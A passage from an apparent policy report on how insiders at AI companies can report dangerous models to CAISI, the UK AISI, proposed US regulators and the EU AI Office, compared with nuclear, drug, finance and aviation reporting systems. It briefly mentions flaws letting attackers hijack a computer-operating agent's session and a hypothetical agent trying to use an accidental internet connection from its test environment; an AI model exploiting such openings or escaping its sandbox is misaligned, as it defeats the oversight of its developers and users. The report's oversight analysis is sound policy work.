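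Protection also depends on whether the insider can prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Ganz and Koch propose that the law presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. To win, the employer would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

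Even a clear legal victory may not repair the damage an insider suffers for reporting. According to AIWI, Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and won both of his legal cases, but he received about £10,000 and is still unemployed.

The evidence on anonymity is mixed. Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers sought it, and two of those four later lost it. AIWI, however, concludes from its 16 anonymous AI safety cases that anonymous reporting is far outpacing public disclosure. All 16 went to journalists, but AIWI found them by searching public sources, where a confidential report to a regulator would not appear. The NRC receives relatively few anonymous reports, perhaps because insiders trust it with their names.

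Anonymity is also harder to preserve at an AI company. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news stories with internal records and work out which employees had seen the leaked information. Even if a recipient keeps an insider's name out of its letters to the company, it has to be careful about quoting a document that only a few people have read.

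Financial rewards probably encourage reporting, though the 30 cases provide little evidence either way. Eight involved financial motives, but only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker rely instead on a review by the economist Niklas Wallmeier, who found that rewards increase reporting in experiments. Evidence on whether payment weakens moral motives is conflicting. The high share of health care frauds that employees exposed also suggests that rewards encourage reporting. But the NRC receives a steady flow of allegations without paying for any, so a channel can work without awards if workers know about it and have somewhere to go when the employer retaliates.

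It is less clear whether replies, deadlines and published results bring in more reports. They ought to, if people stay silent because they expect nothing to happen. The NRC offers all three, and allegations have risen since 2021. But construction at Vogtle and problems at individual plants also affect the number of allegations, and there is no similar nuclear regulator without these features to compare the NRC with.

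The SEC's figures do not show a close link either. Its awards fell sharply in 2025, but tips kept rising, even excluding those from the two bulk senders. Potential insiders may take years to notice that an agency has become less generous or less active. They may also care more about being able to report at all than about the agency's latest results.

Thakur's experience shows why the effect is hard to measure. He tried again after regulators ignored his first letter about Ranbaxy, but a less determined person would have given up, and nobody would have recorded the lost report. To learn more, a new recipient could close each case by asking the insider whether they would report again. It could also survey company staff before and after it starts publishing results.

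Making sure people know the channel exists has better support. Few people had heard of the SEC's old bounty scheme, and it paid hardly anyone. Beri and Baker suspect that low awareness also explains the slow start of the programmes that replaced it. They recommend publicity, mandatory training and an advice service for people unsure whether their concern qualifies. That service would be especially useful for AI, where an evaluator may not know whether a worrying result is a reportable danger or a flaw in the test.

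### What gets a report acted on

Beri and Baker deliberately left out how programmes process reports. Their advice to give an AI office plenty of staff therefore rests on general reasoning and on criticism of the SEC, not on the 30 cases.

The criticism has some force. Beri and Baker cite an estimate of 30 to 50 employees for the SEC's sorting team, which received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024. That is 500 to 830 tips per person, or two to three every working day. An experienced official could read that many but could not interview each sender and check the evidence. The NRC receives about one allegation per working day across the whole agency, which helps explain how it can convene a review board for each. If an AI recipient can quickly set aside mass submissions from the public, its caseload would probably be closer to the NRC's, because frontier developers have relatively few employees.

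But a shortage of staff does not explain the worst failures. The SEC staff working on Madoff lacked the experience to assess the argument against him, which strongly supports giving a recipient its own experts. Expertise is not always enough, however. The NRC failed at Millstone even though it had engineers at the plant, and the FDA failed on Vioxx even though its own scientist had measured the danger.

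Recipients in all four sectors in the table have legal powers, so these sectors provide no evidence of how a recipient would manage without them. The closest example is David Graham's office at the FDA, which could not act on its own findings. A recipient that has powers may also fail to use them, as the SEC did when it could have checked Madoff's trades independently. A recipient therefore needs both the power to get evidence and a rule that tells its staff when to use it.

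The recipient also needs a standard for deciding when a danger is serious enough to act on, separate from the standard that protects the insider. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans, suggests protecting people who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger. Ganz and Koch would judge that belief by what a person with similar expertise would think in the same circumstances. The evaluator with the bioweapons result could meet this test with a few good transcripts, even if later work proved her wrong.

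A recipient would usually need more than a reasonable belief that a model was dangerous before it ordered a company to withdraw it. But if it needed near certainty, it would repeat the FDA's problem with Vioxx, which stayed on sale while its risks were in doubt. One solution is to set two thresholds. A reasonable belief would be enough for the recipient to demand the records and repeat the test, while an order to stop using the model would require confirmation. In an emergency, the recipient could impose a short pause while it checked.

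A recipient with staff, expertise, powers and a clear standard may still be reluctant to question its own earlier decisions. In the Millstone, Vioxx and Madoff cases, the authority had already allowed the practice, approved the product or examined the business, so taking the report seriously meant admitting that it might have been wrong. Ordinary reports may go differently from these famous failures, and from the famous successes in Beri and Baker's cases. The NRC, for example, did act on the complaints at St. Lucie, a plant it already oversaw. Still, when a report challenges an earlier decision, someone who had no part in that decision should choose whether to reopen it, since this precaution takes little effort.

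## Could government AI safety institutes receive reports?

The SEC staff who investigated Madoff could not follow the argument against him. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, would be much less likely to misunderstand a report about a dangerous model. The United States and Britain each have one, and both institutes have tested models before release. But neither institute can force a company to hand over a model or stop using it, so the outcome of a report would depend largely on the company's cooperation.

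### CAISI and AISI

The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to serve as the industry's main government contact for testing and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

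An administration, not Congress, created CAISI, so another administration could reshape it as easily. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would establish CAISI in statute and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the secretary study whether CAISI should become a separate agency within the department. Neither change would make CAISI independent of the secretary.

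The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 without legislation and said at the time that it was not a regulator. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, much more than the up to $10 million that Congress allowed its American counterpart in fiscal year 2024.

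Both institutes test models under voluntary agreements. The American institute signed its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which promised access to major new models before and after release. The agreements can let testers study models closely. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had let AISI examine unreleased versions of its safeguards and a model's private reasoning.

That work shows how quickly the institutes can deal with technical evidence. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Few other public bodies could have found these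 problems, and none of the authorities in the nuclear, drug and financial cases got a company to act so fast. But OpenAI had invited the tests and wanted to fix the flaws, whereas an insider usually turns to an outside recipient because managers have already declined to act.

### What the law says about reporting to them

Neither institute appears to advertise a channel for insiders. An employee could write to a general address or contact a tester they know, but would have no promise of confidentiality, no deadline for a reply and no assurance that anyone was responsible for reading the message.

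American law gives little protection to someone who reports to CAISI. The Defend Trade Secrets Act would cover confidential disclosures to CAISI's staff, who are federal officials, but only if they were made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The evaluator with the bioweapons result could probably meet that condition in version A, where her company published a false safety statement. In version B, where the company published nothing and broke no clear law, she might not, and it could then sue her over any trade secrets in her report.

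The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the leading federal bill on the subject, would protect reports of serious dangers as well as violations when they are made to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general or Congress. CAISI is not a regulator, so a court would have to decide whether a report to it qualified. A short amendment naming CAISI would remove that doubt. In a July 2026 analysis of the bill, AIWI suggested amendments to its reporting channels and warned that the bill could leave out evaluators companies contract to test their models.

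British law is more helpful. Workers who report outside their employer get protection most simply by going to a "prescribed person", a body that the government has listed by order. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive and the Information Commissioner, but as of late 2025 it did not include AISI.

Someone who reports to AISI anyway may still be protected, but must meet more conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. At least one further condition must apply, such as having already told the employer, and a tribunal must consider the report reasonable in all the circumstances. The evaluator told her managers first and has good evidence, so she would have a fair case if she worked in London. But she could not be sure of protection until a tribunal ruled, and by then she might have been out of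 work for a year or more.

Ministers could add AISI to the list of prescribed persons by order, without a new act of Parliament. AISI would then have to publish yearly figures on the disclosures it receives, which would provide some transparency. The change would not give AISI any power over companies.

Confidentiality is uncertain in both countries. The American Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for confidential sources, but it covers only law enforcement records. CAISI enforces no law, so it would probably have to rely on the general exemption for personal privacy. Trade secrets are better protected, because federal employees who disclose them without authority commit a crime. CAISI can turn to other departments for help with hazardous details. In November 2024 it formed a group with the Energy Department, the Defense Department and others to test models for national security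 risks, and some of the group's members routinely handle weapons information.

### How much depends on goodwill

An institute that already tests a company's models could investigate a report without revealing that it had received one. If the evaluator wrote to CAISI, its staff could add questions about biological weapons to their next scheduled tests, and her managers might never suspect that anyone had complained.

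This works only if the company shares the model. The evaluator's company has not released the model and may have no plans to, so it could say there was nothing to test yet. It could also provide a version with stronger safeguards than the one its staff use. CAISI could not demand the original, search company records or question managers under oath.

If the company suspected that a leak had prompted the request, it might also share less with CAISI the next time, and CAISI needs that access for all its other work. Its staff would have to weigh one insider's report against a relationship they have spent years building. They might handle this well, but an evaluator deciding whether to trust them would be right to worry about it. Some of the staff used to work at companies like hers, so they can understand her evidence quickly, but they may also know her managers.

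Both institutes answer to departments that want the AI industry to grow. The Commerce Department promotes American exports, and the British department has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services. Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation when it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Testing and promotion conflict less while the tests are voluntary, but an insider's report can force officials to choose between them.

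CAISI may have more influence in practice than its legal position suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed licensing system for advanced models would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, a warning from CAISI could delay a release even though no statute gives it a veto. But an insider cannot rely on this influence, because no rule states when officials must use it. It is also weakest when the company does not want to release anything.

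Staffing would be a further limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal to require assessments before release and concludes that the requirement would constrain labs only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. It also notes that there are only about five frontier labs, few enough for the government to run the assessments itself. With so few labs, the number of insiders' reports would also be manageable. A team of perhaps ten people could probably read and follow up every serious one if they were not diverted to other work.

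### Would a recipient without powers hear more?

An insider might talk more freely to a body that cannot punish anyone. The best-known evidence for this comes from aviation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but NASA, the space agency, runs it.

The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA jet hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. About six weeks before, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake in the same place. United warned its own pilots, but there was no way to alert other airlines. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the following year because it had technical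 credibility and no power over anyone's career.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a form describing what happened. Experienced analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read it within a few days and may phone with questions. They then remove the part of the form with the person's name, stamp it with the date and send it back as a receipt. NASA sends urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them, and publishes a selection of the anonymised reports in a searchable database. NASA says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who reported.

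Two rules encourage people to use the system. Federal regulations forbid the FAA to use a report to NASA as evidence in an enforcement case. The FAA also waives the penalty for a violation it discovers in some other way, as long as the person meets these conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
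- the person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The FAA can still record that a violation took place. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents, with the names attached, to the Justice Department or the accident investigators.

The system has collected more than two million reports since 1976 and now receives about 100,000 a year, far more than the NRC or the SEC. Some of the difference arises because the United States has several hundred thousand pilots and many airlines pass on reports from their internal programmes. But the original FAA programme struggled to win pilots' trust, which suggests that moving the reports to NASA also helped.

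CAISI's lack of powers would not necessarily be an advantage. Pilots value the waiver because the FAA can suspend their licences, and without a strong regulator NASA would have had nothing to offer them. The system keeps enforcement separate from the first reading of a report but still depends on it, and CAISI has no regulator like the FAA behind it.

Most of these reports also describe a mistake the writer made or shared in, and the writer mainly fears an official penalty. Waiving official penalties would not help the evaluator, who has done nothing wrong and fears her employer.

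Removing names would also give less protection to someone reporting a dangerous AI capability than to a pilot. Thousands of pilots fly into Dulles, so an anonymised account of a bad approach there could have come from almost any of them. An anonymised account of one unreleased model's answers about one pathogen might narrow the source to four or five people.

How well the system works after a report arrives is harder to judge. It has prompted many corrections to charts, procedures and equipment. But the reports are unverified, and because they are voluntary, nobody can calculate from them how often a hazard occurs. NASA also cannot order the FAA to act. Pilots had used the system to report close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan airport before January 2025, when an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided there, killing 67 people. The chair of the National Transportation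 Safety Board, which investigates crashes, said afterwards that the FAA could have spotted the trend in data it already had.

A similar system could still be useful for AI, mainly for errors that engineers would otherwise hide. Suppose an engineer accidentally leaves a test environment connected to the internet, then disconnects it after noticing an agent trying to use the connection. The company may regard this as a minor embarrassment, but ten such reports from four companies would reveal a common weakness before it led to another breach like the one at Hugging Face. CAISI would be well suited to collecting reports of these near misses. However, a report that a company is knowingly running a dangerous model should go to an institution that can intervene.

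### The three bills of late 2026

Congress is considering three bills that would provide some of the missing power. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
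| Sponsors | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Latest step | Discussion draft, 2 December | Introduced in the Senate | Summary, 19 November |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing a model | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

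The SAFE AI Act would give an insider's report the most support. Its evaluators would work inside the companies, like the NRC's resident inspectors, and test models before internal use as well as before release. The insider's company could no longer claim that an unreleased model concerned no one outside the company. The Commerce Secretary could block a release and, in an emergency, order a halt.

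The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Insiders would often be the first to know if a company was violating these requirements, because the evidence would be in its internal research.

The bill's timing is a serious weakness. The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, government evaluators would probably not be in place until about September 2028. Until then, the secretary could stop a model but would have few staff inside the companies to tell him when to do so. Reports from insiders could provide some of that information if there were an institution to receive them.

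The MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing a model, which would give the government leverage similar to the NRC's. That leverage may not extend to models that a company uses only internally. A licensing regulator would also have to judge its own decision whenever an insider challenged a model it had approved, as the FDA did with Vioxx.

The FRONTIER Act started as a narrower bill, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. That bill covered any company that had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Trahan published a summary of her revised bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

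The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts both rely on private verification organisations. An employee may find it natural to raise a concern with the outside tester already examining the model, but the law may not protect that conversation because the tester is a private body. The OpenAI firings show how sharply a company and its staff can disagree about what is allowed. A bill that gives private testers an official role should also protect the people who talk to them.

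*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, transparency, civil penalties and emergency authority, but does not mention whistleblowers. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills does not mention them either. A summary can easily omit a short clause, so this is weak evidence that the bills do not cover whistleblowers, but it suggests that reports from insiders are not central to the bills' design.

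The earlier Great American AI Act had a subtitle on whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 post on the July bill, describes the first FRONTIER Act as the frontier-oversight core of that draft, but its sponsors seem to have left out the whistleblower provisions. Even campaigners for strict regulation have treated whistleblower protections as secondary. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited several whistleblowers' accounts as a reason to act, but they listed whistleblower protections among the other measures that deserved attention, not in the minimum they expected from a federal law.

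This omission would be serious, because each bill would give officials new power over a dangerous model but leave them dependent on the company, its auditors or their own tests to learn about it. For the new regulator to be a workable recipient of reports, the law should protect anyone who reports a serious danger to it, even if the company has broken no rule, and let the regulator order a test based on a credible report.

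A smaller proposal has the same gap. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by Rep. Whitesides's office, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own. Much of that research happens on unreleased models inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing such work. The statement suggests that many people with relevant knowledge want the government to have that knowledge, although signing alongside one's chief executive is much safer than reporting what one's own team has automated.

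### The White House task force and its accord

In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. Clayton ran the SEC, which has a large whistleblower programme, from 2017 to 2020.

The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on some deadlines, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review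 its compliance. The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Neither article mentions a way for staff to report to the task force, the auditors or the board committee. The intelligence agencies have a whistleblower system, with an inspector general who can pass urgent matters to Congress, but it serves their own employees and contractors. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force, but that does not give ordinary employees of AI companies access to this system.

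The auditors could become useful recipients if the companies allowed it. They will be in regular contact with technical staff and should be able to understand a worrying test result. But the company chooses and pays them, they have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges are voluntary. The auditors will also be insiders, so if one of them finds a danger that the company ignores, the gap that AIWI identified in protection for contracted evaluators could leave that auditor unprotected too.

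The task force could fix part of this without legislation by asking the six companies to promise in writing not to punish or sue anyone who reports a serious danger to CAISI. An employee might be able to enforce that promise as part of a contract, depending on its wording. The promise would be much weaker than a statute, but the companies could make it by the January deadline.

### The evaluator's report to an institute

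In version A, the evaluator sends CAISI her transcripts and the company's statement that the model passed its biological safety tests. A CAISI specialist could tell within days whether the transcripts contradict the statement. CAISI could not penalise the company for deception, so it would need to send the case, with an explanation of the evidence, to an authority that can. That explanation might be CAISI's most valuable contribution, because a lawyer who investigates false statements may not know how to read the transcripts.

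In version B, CAISI would understand the danger equally well but would have no deception case to pass on. It could ask the company for access and urge it to restrict the model. A company that valued its relationship with the government might agree, and the danger could end within a week. If the company refused, CAISI could alert the Commerce Secretary and the agencies responsible for biological security, but the evaluator could not know whether any of them had authority to act.

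In the second case, the SAFE AI Act would let a government evaluator inside the company repeat the whistleblower's test on the model that the staff were using. The secretary could order a halt if the danger was serious and immediate. The whistleblower would still need a law that protected her when she told the government where to look.

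## How does the EU AI Office's whistleblower channel work?

Unlike CAISI and AISI, the EU AI Office can demand access to a company's model, and the company risks a fine if it refuses. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. In November 2025, about eight months before those enforcement powers began, it opened the AI Act Whistleblower Tool. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls the tool the world's first specialised AI whistleblowing channel. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it is not neutral, but it admits it cannot verify the protections in practice.

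### Filing a report

The European Commission opens its whistleblower tool to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models. The tool also covers certain AI systems that the Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot built by the model's own developer. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies alongside employees. An outside evaluator hired by the company should therefore qualify, which is less certain under the leading American bill.

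The insider fills in an online form in any official EU language and can attach documents, without having to give a name. The tool then provides a secure inbox where the insider can answer the Office's questions while staying anonymous. According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports, and they need the insider's consent to share identifying information with anyone outside the Office.

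The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 working days whether the matter falls within its remit. It promises feedback on its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases. If the report belongs elsewhere, the Office can direct the insider to a national authority. Otherwise it can open an investigation.

Reports should normally concern a possible violation of the AI Act. But the Office also invites information on "other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", and Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* says the Office will accept reports about the internal governance of AI companies. Legal protection covers a narrower range of reports, so insiders who send information the Office invites may not be protected.

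The Office also has two complaints channels, and an insider who picks the wrong one gives up anonymity.

| | Whistleblower Tool | Complaint Tool | Downstream channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People who work with a provider | Any person or organisation | Companies that build on another company's model |
| Anonymous | Yes | No | No |
| Subject | General-purpose models and AI systems the Office supervises | Only AI systems the Office supervises | Only model providers' duties |

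The European Commission tells people not to use the Complaint Tool to report breaches of the articles that set out model providers' duties. A member of the public who finds that a model gives expert help with biological weapons therefore has no obvious form to fill in, though an employee of the developer does. The downstream channel carries a further risk because the accused company can get access to the complaint file, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, which also reports that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it.

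### Protection since August 2026

For its first eight months, the tool offered insiders little beyond confidentiality. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not yet protect employees who broke a nondisclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. AIWI argued that the Act is a product safety law and that existing rules already covered it. The Commission accepted only that some reports might qualify under EU law on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security.

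The gap closed on 2 August 2026, when the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), began to cover reports of AI Act infringements. Insiders are protected if they had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and concerned a breach the Directive covers. They can report to their employer, a national authority or an EU body such as the AI Office, in any order. Someone fired after telling only a manager is still protected, unlike Paul Somers under the Dodd-Frank Act.

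An insider does not have to be right about a breach, and the definition of a breach is fairly broad. It includes acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording, breaches that are very likely to occur, and attempts to conceal a breach.

An insider who suffers for reporting also has an easier case to prove than in most American systems. Once she shows that she made a report and suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had good grounds for its actions. This presumption has no time limit, unlike the 90-day one that Ganz and Koch propose for American law. Forbidden reprisals include dismissal, bad references, industry blacklisting and psychiatric referrals.

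The Directive also deals with gagging agreements more thoroughly than the SEC's rule does. An insider does not break a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach, and the same test applies to trade secrets. No contract can waive these rights, including an exit agreement like OpenAI's. However, the protection does not cover someone who commits a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the evidence, and it does not override rules on classified information.

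### When an insider can go public

The Directive protects some public disclosures, which American law seldom does for private-sector employees. An insider can go public after reporting to an authority that takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or that an authority is colluding with the company.

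The Directive sets the three-month limit for national authorities, and the AI Office has only promised to follow it. People who report to EU bodies are protected under the Directive on the same terms as those who report to national authorities, so a failure to respond in time should have the same effect in either case. But this is not explicit in the text, and an insider would want a lawyer's opinion before relying on it.

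The evaluator with the bioweapons result could probably argue that the danger was imminent, but that would not protect everything she might publish. A court could find that releasing the instructions the model produced was unnecessary, because the public does not need them to learn that the company ignored a danger. She would be much safer publishing a description of the test than the transcripts.

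### Why the country matters

The Directive requires governments to pass their own laws, so an insider who loses her job must rely on the law of a particular country. Koivula and Koch, in a guide written before the AI Act's protections began, reported that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025. But in 2024 the Commission found that several of these laws needed improvement, including in what they covered and how well they protected people from retaliation. Koivula and Koch also warned that some countries might be slow to add the AI Act to their laws, and that Ireland had not yet named a body to receive protected disclosures about AI.

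EU countries can also decide whether national authorities must accept anonymous reports, and they have applied the rules on public disclosure differently. Two colleagues, one in Paris and one in Dublin, could therefore send the AI Office the same report and have different legal prospects if the company fired them. The Office could not reinstate either of them, because national courts and authorities handle retaliation cases.

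Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection and to be able to pass cases to Brussels. The case for going through a national authority is weaker now that the Office has its own channel. That route may still suit an insider whose national authority has a good record of protecting people, but more officials will know about the report.

### From a request to a fine

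Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, sets out the powers that a report could trigger. The Commission can ask a model's provider for its documentation and other information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. It must consult a board of member states' representatives before an evaluation. The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

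The law calls all of these "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one or gives a misleading answer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond.

The Office can evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm, even if it does not suspect a breach. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask for safeguards. But the Directive protects only reports of breaches, so insiders have no clear right to report some of the dangers that the Office can act on. A legislature could fix this by protecting anyone who reasonably reports a danger that the Office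 has the power to investigate.

Model providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an insider's report about an older model may concern a duty that does not bind the company yet.

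The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change the whistleblower clause or the main powers over models, but it gave the Office more power over the AI systems it supervises directly. For those systems, officials can now enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Inspections would be valuable after an insider's report, but they are limited to the EU, and most frontier developers do their research in the United States.

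The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. An insider who reports a fault in one of these systems before then may have a weaker claim to protection, because the company may not have broken any rule that applies yet.

### The people who would read the evidence

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Britain's AISI, which has no comparable powers, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

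The Office took a long time to fill some of its most important jobs. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had good researchers but no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser. A panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the Office to a dangerous model and help evaluate it.

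Whether the AI Office has enough staff to evaluate reports depends on how much other work they have. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units responsible for compliance and advanced models have 71 people, with about 40 more posts to come in 2027, for a total of roughly 111. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Office could probably handle a few serious reports a month, but each evaluation would compete for staff time with its routine supervision of every provider.

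The Office is more independent of American developers than CAISI is, because it does not rely on their goodwill for access. But it is not entirely separate from those who promote the industry, since the Commission also wants European businesses to adopt AI, and Abate's role covers innovation and adoption as well as testing.

### How much insiders use it

The Office does not appear to have published any figures on how many people have used the tool or what happened to their reports. The Commission's older channels give a rough idea of how many reports to expect. AI CERTs' *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement*, a blog post by a company that sells AI certifications, says that the Commission received 20 whistleblower reports in 2024 under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. That channel opened at the end of April, so the yearly rate would be about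 30. The post also says that the Commission's anonymous tool for competition cases has received about 100 messages a year since 2017. It gives no figure for the similar channel under the Digital Services Act, which governs online content.

If the AI tool attracted 30 reports a year, each of its three staff would have about ten and could read them closely. But without figures, outsiders can't tell whether insiders know about the tool, whether the Office meets its deadlines, or whether any report has led it to question a company. Even if the tool received no reports, that could mean either that insiders distrust it or that they have seen nothing to report.

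The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly figures on reports, investigations and outcomes if they hold these centrally. It does not require this of the AI Office, but the Office could publish the same figures as long as it left out details that might identify someone in a small group.

An early report on how the Office uses its powers comes from Forkast, a trade site. It says that on 29 August 2026 the Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that it issued no fines in the first 32 days of enforcement. Forkast does not suggest that an insider prompted the requests. If the report is accurate, such broad requests could help hide a source, because a company that receives the same questions as 30 others has less reason to suspect its own staff.

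### Reporting to Brussels from California

An employee at an American developer's headquarters can use the tool but will usually have no EU protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch explain that the protection applies only if EU law governs the working relationship. An American employed in Paris qualifies, and so does someone in the United States with an EU employment contract.

AIWI thinks some Americans will report to the AI Office anyway because of its expertise, its confidentiality and the prospect of enforcement. It compares them to people outside the US who report to the SEC, and who received about 20% of its whistleblower awards in 2021. But the SEC can pay those people for the risk they take, and the AI Office offers no awards. AIWI adds that an American who also reports to the SEC might get separate protection if the company misled its shareholders.

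The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects confidential disclosures to American officials but does not mention foreign officials, so a company could sue an employee who sent its test methods to the EU AI Office. A lawyer might be able to help her describe the danger in a report without revealing the methods, but the Office would then have less evidence to justify an evaluation.

### The evaluator in Paris and in San Francisco

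Suppose first that the evaluator works in Paris under a French contract. In version A, if her company is about to release the model in the EU, she can report a likely breach of its duty to reduce systemic risks, and report the false safety statement as an attempt to conceal that breach. The Office could request the complete test records and run its own evaluation. If the company repeated the false claim in its reply, the Commission could fine it for that alone. If she had reported to CAISI instead, it would have had to find another authority to take the case.

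In version B, where the company has said nothing, the AI Act may still help her, because a provider that knows about such a danger and does nothing may be breaking the law. But the company has not released the model, and Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive protects reports of risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. Her argument would be fairly good if a European release were likely, but much weaker if the company planned to keep the model for its own staff. The Office's powers might be equally uncertain, since several of its remedies are designed for models that are on the market.

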